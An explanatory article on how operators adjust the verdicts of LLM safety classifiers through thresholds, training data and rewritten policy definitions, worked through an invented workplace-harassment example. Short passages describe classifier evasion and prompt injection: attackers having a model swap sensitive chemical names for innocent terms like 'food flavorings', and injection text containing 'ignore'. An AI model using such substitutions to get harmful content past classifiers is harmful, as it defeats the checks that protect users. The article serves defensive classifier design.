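# Changing what a language model's safety classifier flags, by new training data or a rewritten definition

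## What is a safety classifier, and what determines its verdicts?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that decides whether a message or conversation falls into an unwanted category, such as harassment, self-harm or help with building weapons. It is usually smaller than the language model that answers the user. Companies that run language models use these classifiers, as do businesses that build products on those models.

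Every safety classifier is based on a written definition of what does and does not belong to the unwanted category. Developers also call this definition a policy, a specification, a taxonomy or a constitution. When the classifier's verdicts are wrong, the operator can change its training examples or rewrite the definition. The effect of either change depends on how the definition reaches the classifier, which varies between designs.

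In an invented example, an employer gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, and a harassment classifier checks the conversations. An employee types, "My manager, Karen Holt, shouted at me in front of the whole team again. Help me write to HR." The classifier flags the message as harassment, but it is a complaint about harassment, and the employer wants the assistant to help with such complaints.

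### What the classifier reads, and what it returns

In the simplest arrangement, the classifier reads only what the user has typed, before it reaches the model. Another classifier can read the model's reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard model of that name, treats these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant advises stealing one from a zoo. The advice counts as criminal planning even if the question does not.

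However, a classifier that reads only the reply can miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent terms such as "food flavorings", which left little evidence of harm in the reply itself. Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The employer needs the same context to avoid flagging legitimate letters. A letter that accuses a named manager of humiliating her staff looks hostile on its own, but the employee's request makes clear that it is a grievance.

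Some classifiers check more than the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models also cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. Some classifiers judge a reply while the model is still writing it. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates after every token (a word or a piece of one) how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a set level.

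A classifier's raw output is usually a score, a number that rises with the likelihood that the item belongs to the category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which returns eight scores for each text, one per category. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists the categories concerned. Its score is the probability that the model assigns to that first word. A newer kind of classifier reasons about the definition before it answers, and developers can read the reasoning along with the conclusion. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release of two such models.

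The operator decides what happens after a verdict, and blocking is only the most obvious choice. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends a flagged request about virology to the less capable Opus 5 and notifies the user, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned automatic switching off. It blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes a similar switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs a further automated check that delays the reply, and after repeated flags it may temporarily apply that check to every request from the account. OpenAI says that a notice about this check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

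An operator can also just log the flag or send the item to a person, but human review is expensive. Wang and Li (2025) cite this cost in *OpenGuardrails*, a paper about their own guard product, as their reason for not offering a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe.

A flag can also send the traffic to a more accurate classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second one, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Only the second classifier can stop a reply. A wrong flag from the first wastes some compute but doesn't block the reply by itself, so the operator can let the first classifier flag generously.

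When a flag reaches the user, the verdict can look absurd and still follow from the boundary the operator drew. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it preferred many false alarms to delaying the release by weeks or months.

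### Where the definition sits

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is a fixed-category classifier. It learned its categories in training and needs no definitions when it runs. Markov and colleagues wrote definitions of the categories into the instructions for annotators. Harassment, for instance, is content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", or that makes harassment more likely. The annotators labelled thousands of texts by these instructions, and the team held regular calibration sessions to settle ambiguous cases and sharpen the instructions. The team then trained the model on the labelled texts, but not on the definitions. OpenAI says such classifiers have to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

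If the employer's classifier is of this type, rewriting the definition to exempt complaints about managers will change no verdict until somebody relabels examples and retrains the classifier. Any vagueness in the definition will also make the labels inconsistent. An employee's complaint will very probably annoy the manager it names, so under the wording above, one careful annotator might mark it as harassment and the next might not.

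In December 2023, Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard, which moved the definition into the prompt. Llama Guard is a definition-reading classifier, meaning that it receives the definition as text with every item it judges. Its prompt contains a numbered list of categories describing what is and is not allowed in each, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the required answer format. An operator can replace the categories and run the same model.

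Llama Guard's verdicts depend partly on its training and partly on the categories listed in its prompt. Meta fine-tuned it (trained an existing language model further) on examples that its in-house red team had labelled under a single taxonomy of six unsafe categories. A model trained this way might learn those six categories and ignore the list in its prompt. To try to prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the prompt in some training examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the right answer depended on which categories the prompt contained.

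OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, goes further by letting the developer supply any policy along with the content. The model then reasons about how the policy applies to the content to reach a verdict. OpenAI had first built an in-house tool of this type, Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. The verdict therefore depends on earlier training as well as the definition, because training shapes how the model interprets what it reads. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

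The remaining design dates from January 2025 and uses the definition to produce the training data. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution for chemical weapons that describes harmful content (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and harmless content (such as explaining high-school chemistry). A language model then generated the classifier's training examples from it. The classifier runs without the constitution, much as OpenAI's 2022 classifier runs without its taxonomy. Changing the constitution therefore still requires retraining, but the language model does most of the writing and labelling that annotators used to do. Anthropic went through this process for Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026.

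Operators combine these designs. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. The small classifiers' learned behaviour and the written policy therefore both set the boundary of the category. A new policy changes Safety Reasoner's verdicts but not the small classifiers, so Safety Reasoner never applies it to content they miss.

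### Measuring the errors

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags something acceptable and a false negative when it misses something that violates the definition. Counting these errors requires reference labels (sometimes called golden labels), which are the verdicts that developers treat as correct when they train or score a classifier.

Suppose that the employer is very large, and that its staff hold 1,000,000 conversations a day with the assistant. Harassment occurs in 0.9% of them, which makes 9,000. The classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A day then looks like this:

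| | Harassing | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 7,200 | 9,910 | 17,110 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 981,090 | 982,890 |
| Total | 9,000 | 991,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of cells in this table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags, here 9,910 out of 991,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of violating items that it misses, 1,800 out of 9,000, or 20%. Recall is the other 80%, the share of violating items that it catches. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

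$$\text{precision}=\frac{7{,}200}{7{,}200+9{,}910}\approx 42\%$$

More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier errs on only 1% of acceptable conversations. The cause is the base rate, the frequency of harassment in the traffic. Acceptable conversations outnumber harassing ones by about 110 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the harassing ones. Real traffic can have an even lower base rate. In random samples of OpenAI's production traffic, Markov and colleagues found harassment in 0.55% of texts, and content of any undesired category in 3.4%. At 0.55%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 31%.

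With numbers like these, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. If the employer halves the false-positive rate to 0.5% and recall stays at 80%, the wrong flags fall to 4,955 and precision rises to 59%. Raising recall from 80% to 90% instead would catch another 900 harassing conversations but bring precision only to 45%, and it may well be harder.

F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

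$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The employer's classifier has an F1 of 55%, which rises to 68% after the halving. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging nearly everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. Google's machine-learning course gives the example of a class that appears 1% of the time, where a model that never predicts it is 99% accurate. The employer's classifier is 98.8% accurate, and switching it off would raise accuracy to 99.1%.

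None of these averages shows which kinds of conversation the errors affect. If complaints about managers are rare enough, the classifier could wrongly flag half of them and still have a false-positive rate of 1% over all conversations, and the typical employee would never notice.

Nobody has reference labels for a million conversations a day, so operators estimate error rates from samples. Even without labels, they can measure the share of traffic that the classifier flags, and developers often report this share or a similar figure. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found a flag rate of 0.05% for their later system in a shadow run, in which a new version judges live traffic but nobody acts on its verdicts. Such figures put an upper limit on how often the classifier disrupts ordinary users, but they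 don't separate correct flags from wrong ones or measure misses.

### The threshold

Between the score and the verdict sits the threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Wang and Li spell out the calculation for a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each of the two words a raw value, $z$, and the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

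The system flags the item if this probability is at least τ, a number between 0 and 1 that the operator can set anew for every request. Changing τ takes no new examples, no training and no rewriting, which makes it a third way to alter verdicts and by far the cheapest. (Some guard models lack the setting. Wang and Li name Qwen3Guard, a competitor of their own product, which returns text labels and a choice between a strict and a loose mode.)

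A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and a lower one does the reverse. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against using 0.5 as a default when one class is rare or when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds to get the flag rates they wanted. In one version of their system, they set the accurate classifier's threshold so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the threshold of the screening classifier, which uses less compute, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

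The employer could try the same. Suppose it raises the threshold until the false-positive rate drops to 0.5%, and recall drops to 65% as a result (an invented figure; the real one depends on the classifier). Wrong flags fall to 4,955, as before, but the classifier now misses 3,150 harassing conversations a day instead of 1,800, and precision reaches 54% rather than 59%.

The trade-off is worse for some categories than for others. Markov and colleagues summarise it with the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On their public test set, their classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content and 0.62 for harassment. An operator may find no acceptable threshold for a category like harassment.

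Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. Suppose the complaint about Karen Holt scores 0.83 and a message threatening a colleague scores 0.78. Any threshold that lets the complaint through also lets the threat through. To make the threat score higher than the complaint, the employer has to change the classifier's training or the text it reads.

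## How does changing the training data change the verdicts?

The employer wants the complaint about Karen Holt to score lower than the threat against a colleague. It can do this by fine-tuning the classifier on more examples of both kinds, labelling the complaints "acceptable" and the threats "harassment". In each round of fine-tuning, the classifier scores a labelled example, and a formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label. The training program then calculates how much a small change in each of the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its scores, would change the loss. These values together are the gradient. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, so the same text now gets a different score.

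For yes-or-no verdicts the usual loss is cross-entropy. If $p$ is the score and $y$ the label (1 for violating, 0 for acceptable), it is

$$L=-\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Confident mistakes change the parameters most because they have a higher loss. An acceptable example that scores 0.1 has a loss of 0.11, while one that scores 0.9 has a loss of 2.30.

### A worked update

A toy version of the employer's classifier is small enough to train by hand. It looks at two features of a text: whether it names a real person ($x_1$) and whether its wording is hostile ($x_2$). Each is 1 or 0. The score is

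$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

Both weights start at 2, the bias $b$ starts at −1, and the threshold is 0.5. A calm complaint that names a manager has the features (1, 0), so $z=1$ and the score is 0.73. The classifier flags it because a name has the same weight as hostility.

With a step size of 1, one gradient step changes each weight by $-(p-y)x$ and the bias by $-(p-y)$. The correct label is "acceptable", so $y=0$ and $p-y$ is 0.73. The weight on naming a person falls from 2 to 1.27 and the bias from −1 to −1.73. The weight on hostility stays at 2 because the complaint contains none. The complaint now scores 0.39, so the classifier no longer flags it.

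Suppose the employer runs a second update on the same complaint. The complaint's score drops to 0.23, but the bias, which is part of every score, falls again, to −2.12. A hostile text that names nobody, (0, 1), scored 0.73 at the start and now scores 0.47, so the classifier no longer flags it, even though the employer never trained the classifier on a hostile text.

Including a violating example in the same update prevents this. The last column of the table shows the result when both updates use the complaint and the hostile text together, correctly labeled, and add up the changes.

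| Text | At the start | After one update on the complaint | After two | After two updates on both texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaint naming a manager (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Hostile text naming nobody (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Hostile text naming a person (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The two examples push the bias in opposite directions, so training corrects the classifier mostly by changing the weights. The weight on naming falls to 0.82 and the weight on hostility rises to 2.58, as the employer wanted.

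The violating example has to be fairly close to the boundary. If the classifier already scores a vicious threat at 0.99, then $p-y$ is only −0.01, and training on the threat does little to counteract the other examples. A message that uses the form of a grievance to humiliate a manager is closer to the boundary, so it has a much larger effect.

A real classifier has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them stands for "names a person". Still, largely the same parameters produce the scores of the complaint and the threat, so training on one moves the other, and it is much harder to predict how far. Markov and colleagues tried to limit such interference by giving each of their eight categories its own small output network on top of the shared model. This worked better than a single output network for all eight, but the model underneath was still common to them. When they added 69,000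 synthetic examples, mostly to stop false flags for hate, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hate and fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence. (That category is rare in real traffic, so its figure may be noisy.)

### What to change in the data

Wrong labels in the existing data are the first thing to look for. If annotators wrongly marked two hundred complaints about managers as harassment, those labels will counteract fifty new complaints that are labelled correctly. OpenAI's team looked for such mistakes by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They treated an example as suspect if its score and label disagreed. Auditors read a random portion of the suspect examples, and if more than 30% had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the suspect examples.

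The loss can also expose bad labels. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) removed examples whose loss stayed unusually high after training had settled. This raised a 300-million-parameter classifier's F1 from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard, another public dataset. *Xuanwu* (2026) filtered the data for its moderation model more heavily, using other models to check the labels, rescoring the examples by loss, and keeping about 70,000 of the 840,000 examples in one dataset.

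Automatic cleaning, however, favors the majority label even when it is wrong. If most complaints about managers are mislabeled, the few correctly labeled ones have the highest loss, and the filter deletes them. Somebody therefore has to read the examples the filter selects before it deletes them.

Adding acceptable examples that resemble violations suits a different problem, where the labels are right but the classifier has learned a shortcut. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) had learned to flag text just because it contained words such as "ignore". Some newer guard models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that IBM's Granite model flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other models flagged none.

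Markov and colleagues' classifier could flag the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To counter such shortcuts, they wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it safe. This way, neither the insult nor the word "black" predicts the label by itself. These templates made up the 69,000 examples that helped with detecting hate. *SafetyPairs* (2025) similarly paired each unsafe image with a nearly identical safe one. When data were scarce, small classifiers trained on such pairs beat those trained on unpaired examples.

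Look-alikes may fix only the cases that resemble them. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security and related topics, 872 from public collections and 600 they wrote themselves. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but still flagged 31% of the public prompts. Training on harmless look-alikes in the style of the researchers' own prompts nearly eliminated false flags on those prompts, but most of the false flags on the public prompts remained, and adding more look-alikes did not help. Shire and Kim did not test look-alikes that match the public prompts. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The employer could still have the same problem. If its HR department writes four hundred tidy complaints for training, the classifier may learn to pass tidy complaints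 but continue to flag the ones that angry employees actually type.

Another problem with training on the errors people report is that almost all of them will be acceptable messages that the classifier wrongly flagged. An employee notices when the assistant refuses to help with a complaint and may well report it. Hardly anyone reports harassment that the classifier let through, and the person who typed it is the least likely to. The toy classifier shows the effect of training on a set made up almost entirely of acceptable examples.

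So the operator has to go looking for missed violations, and if they are very rare, it may have to invent some. For self-harm, OpenAI's team had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator and the type of text. Later they used real violations as models for more, and people labelled the results. When they instead added machine-written examples without such checks, twice as many as they had labelled examples, the classifier got worse. (Generating the data from a written definition is a more systematic version of this, and a later section covers it.)

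Translating or paraphrasing a correctly labeled example gives the classifier more wordings with the same label. This is useful when the classifier judges one wording correctly and another incorrectly, or has seen little of a language. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on those languages. A paraphrase helps only if the original label is still correct for it. Ilin and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase prompts, and one of their instructions was to replace some words with offensive ones that sound the same, which could easily turn an acceptable prompt into a violating one.

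The researchers generated up to a million training examples, a fifth of them paraphrases, with uneven results. With 100,000 examples, F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but F1 on WildGuard fell from 0.83 to 0.78. With the full million, F1 on WildGuard rose to 0.86, while F1 on ToxicChat fell to 0.55. Discarding the examples least similar to real ones raised F1 on ToxicChat to 0.77, a much larger improvement than adding examples had produced.

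An operator can also change the proportions of the training examples without changing the examples themselves. Counting each complaint three times triples its weight in training. Changing the share of violations has a broader effect. A classifier trained on data with 40% violations and used on data with 1% will tend to score everything too high, so the operator then has to choose a new threshold.

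### Choosing what people should label

Nearly all traffic is harmless and easy to classify, so labelling a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT course notes, gives a simple theoretical case in which the error after $n$ labels shrinks like $2^{-n}$ with active learning and like $1/n$ with random sampling. If the boundary between two classes is a point on a line, for example, each well-chosen label can halve the interval that could contain it.

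In 2022 OpenAI's team used active learning to choose texts for labelling, combining three streams of production traffic: a random sample, texts that scored above a threshold, and texts that scored close to 0.5. They compared this with purely random sampling, starting from 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning violated some category and 6.41% were harassment, both about twelve times the shares in the random samples. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category. The employer would find its wrongly flagged complaints among the texts that scored above the threshold.

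More recent evidence shows less benefit from active learning. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments and compared four active learning methods with random sampling. None was reliably better. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about came closest, with an average score of 0.658 against 0.647 for random sampling when people supplied the labels. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because much of the benefit in OpenAI's experiment came from finding rare violations. In the TikTok study, a language model had already done that by selecting comments relevant to immigration, and the methods chose from a sample of 3,800 of these. People marked roughly a fifth of the test comments from the same sample as hostile. An employer with harassment in fewer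 than 1% of conversations is closer to OpenAI's situation.

Uncertainty is also a poor way to find mistakes that a classifier makes with confidence. In one training run, Shire and Kim's best detector gave 32.1% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less, with little in between, so a search around 0.5 would find few of its false flags. Training on labels from language models may make this problem worse. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors. The share was 11–30% with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5.

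*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) recommends disagreement as an alternative signal for concentrating new synthetic examples near difficult policy boundaries. At Google Ads, Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, looked for similar ads with opposite labels. A language model first labels a huge number of ads as, say, clickbait or harmless. The program then clusters the ads in each group by similarity, finds where clickbait and harmless clusters overlap, and picks out the closest pairs with opposite labels. Experts judge these pairs, and some of their verdicts are used for fine-tuning and the rest for evaluation. The cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts matches their agreement with each other or stops improving. The toy classifier needed pairs like these, such as a complaint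 and an attack in almost the same words.

Ilin and colleagues selected training examples by difficulty. They used a small model to calculate each example's loss and discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors. From the rest they kept the examples with above-average loss, which they call "hard but learnable". They then trained a larger model on these examples and used it to write 10,000 new ones for the classifier. The classifier's F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.85 on WildGuard but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat, even though the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The classifier had probably become better at ranking conversations, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold used to calculate F1. A new threshold might have recovered much of the drop in F1.

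They then rewarded the larger model directly for examples that the classifier got wrong. The larger model soon began writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text, because wrong labels are very hard for the classifier to predict. After a second round, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.47 and the area under the curve to 0.69.

### How many examples are enough

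Krause and Chang found that a model of 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more closely after training on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples than after training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model of 1.8 billion parameters barely improved on the easier task (0.24 to 0.25) and did not change on the harder one.

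These are a company's own results, and the comparison changed several things at once. The small sets had better-chosen examples, better labels and a higher share of violations (about 40%, against about 5% in the crowdsourced data). The better labels may explain much of the gain. Crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts' at 0.59 and 0.41, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and 0.78. Krause and Chang say that a small set reliably beats crowdsourced data only if agreement among its labellers exceeds about 0.8.

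That condition is hard to meet for a category like harassment. In Hakimi and colleagues' first pilot, annotators who had to decide in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants agreed at only 0.175 on a related scale. When the researchers split the decision into two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively, agreement rose to moderate. The employer could likewise ask separately whether a message names a colleague and whether it attacks that colleague or reports what the colleague did.

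Language models also labelled better with the two questions, though not on every topic. Every version Hakimi and colleagues tried marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. An employer that uses a language model to relabel its complaints should check whether the model also flags too many of them.

Larger training sets bring diminishing returns. With one of Hakimi and colleagues' four base models, F1 (averaged over hostile and other comments) was 0.68 with 530 randomly chosen human labels and 0.73 with 3,800. With GPT-5.2 labels, it was 0.76 with 3,800 and 0.77 with nearly 25,000, and another base model did worse with the larger GPT-5.2 set than with the smaller one. *LionGuard 2* (2025), on a moderation system designed for local use, notes that training even small guard models often takes more than a million labelled examples, but that is for building a model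 that covers many categories. Moving one boundary in an existing classifier is a much smaller job, and a few hundred careful pairs are a reasonable first attempt.

### Continuing, adding an adapter or starting again

Once it has the new data, the operator can train the current classifier further. This is quick, and Krause and Chang do it in every round. But old examples don't influence this training unless the operator includes them, so the classifier can lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

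Most of the evidence concerns language models that answer users. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that such models often lose safety behaviour when fine-tuned on harmless data. Adding well-chosen safety examples equal to 0.05% of the training data reduced harmful outputs by up to 41%. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies the same problem in guard models, fine-tuning WildGuard, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard on 2,000 examples from a general instruction-following dataset to imitate routine adaptation without bad intent.

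The usual precaution is replay, which means mixing a sample of the old training data into the new. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a method that can use such a sample to certify an update mathematically, and tests it on tasks including content moderation. With replay, the employer would add old examples of threats, insults and ordinary office talk to each batch of complaints.

Adapter training leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. In the common variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix $W$ becomes

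$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and only they change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. This saves memory, and the operator can restore the old classifier by removing the adapter. But while the adapter is in place it affects every item the classifier scores, including those that have nothing to do with managers. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) lists content moderation among the abilities that fine-tuning can damage, and adds safeguards to LoRA training for that reason.

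Retraining from scratch usually means going back to the general-purpose model and fine-tuning it on the whole corrected dataset. This is the cleanest way to remove the influence of wrong labels, because the new classifier is not trained on them. Hakimi and colleagues retrained after every round of labelling, which is practical with small models. Large models require more computation, and MIT's notes suggest collecting labels in batches to reduce the number of rounds. LionGuard 2 avoids most of this computation by using ready-made embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so only a small classifier on top needs training.

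Retraining a classifier from scratch can also change its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the new data. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times on the same examples, varying only the random seed. The threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Overall performance at these thresholds was similar, but an operator that retrained its classifier and kept the old threshold could get very different verdicts.

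The employer may find any of these too much when it has only a handful of complaints. *LiSA* (2026) argues that retraining is poorly suited to failures that are sparse and found through occasional user reports. Its method keeps the guardrail's parameters fixed and organises the reports into reusable guidance for the guardrail to use later.

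## How does rewriting the definition change the verdicts?

The employer can also rewrite the definition of harassment without changing the classifier's parameters. In a definition-reading classifier, the edit takes effect with the next conversation because the definition is part of the model's input. A fixed-category classifier must still be retrained on relabelled examples.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) is named for the practice of placing the rules directly in a language model's prompt. When annotators instead label a large dataset, some misread the rules, but the number of labels evens out many of their mistakes. Policy-as-prompt has no such dataset, so the rules must state every distinction the operator wants.

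### Why one sentence is not enough

Many published definitions are too short for that. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) collects several companies' definitions of harassment. The main sentence of OpenAI's definition is "Content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target." This defines harassment as harassing language and doesn't answer the employer's question. For example, an employee who quotes her manager's insults in a letter to HR has typed harassing language.

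A definition this short may barely constrain the people who apply it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly split the annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
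|---|---:|---:|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. The annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinion, so they were probably giving their own opinion too.

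Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation collects people's differing views, so disagreement is part of the data. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one view set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied them or that they are inadequate. The employer needs prescriptive annotation because the classifier has to enforce one rule about complaints, regardless of annotators' own views. Someone at the company must therefore decide the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this decision can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

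### What a usable definition contains

Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco AI Defense, write prescriptive definitions that they call constitutions. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. It is built around three required elements (a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour) and lists what does and doesn't count as each. The model checks the elements in the order set by a flowchart and does not flag the conversation if any is absent. Most of the rest is rulings on boundary cases, worked examples that explain each label, and an instruction, for doubtful cases, to flag only when every element is unambiguously present.

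Cisco already had much of this material in a public description, a workbook for human labellers and a prompt in the program code. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment, and somebody had to settle each contradiction. The employer may well find similar contradictions between its staff handbook and HR's procedures.

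A much shorter definition on the same plan could look like this:

Under the rewritten definition, the classifier labels a conversation "harassment" only if three conditions hold. It checks them in order and labels the conversation "acceptable" as soon as one fails. First, the conversation must concern a real person whom colleagues could identify, which excludes fictional characters and the assistant. Second, the user must want to frighten, humiliate or hurt this person. Describing or reporting the person's conduct doesn't meet this condition, even if the user is angry. Third, the user must threaten or degrade the person, seek text that does so, or plan repeated unwanted contact. A single threat meets this condition. "My manager, Karen Holt, shouted at me in front of the whole team again. Help me write to HR." is acceptable because the second condition fails. Quoting a threat or insult to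 report it is also acceptable, as in "Karen Holt told me I was a waste of a salary. Is that bullying?" But "Write to Karen Holt that if she reports me, I'll be waiting at her car" is harassment because all three conditions hold. "Turn this into a funny complaint for the team chat, so everyone sees how pathetic Karen Holt is" is harassment because the user wants to humiliate her. Asking for help improving a threat is also harassment, as is complaining about a person while threatening them. If a condition is still unclear after the classifier has read the whole conversation, it uses the label "review".

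The exemption depends on what the user is doing, not on whom the message names. Adding "complaints about managers are not harassment" to the old sentence would be quicker and would let through the complaint about Karen Holt, but it might also let through a threat worded as a complaint. The remark about a single threat also matters because Cisco's first harassment definition required "sustained" targeting, which, read strictly, excludes one threat to wait at somebody's car.

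The employer's definition covers only what the user is trying to do. Berlin and Swanda have the model give a separate verdict on content, meaning harmful material anywhere in the conversation. If an employee asks for a summary of a forum thread in which people abuse a colleague, the summary may contain harassment that the employee never wanted. An operator with both verdicts can block the content, log the intent, or do both.

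### Length and wording

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a maker of open-source moderation tools, recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The guide advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", provide a route to manual review for ambiguous cases, and state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. It also recommends specifying the exact form of the answer near the top and again before the examples.

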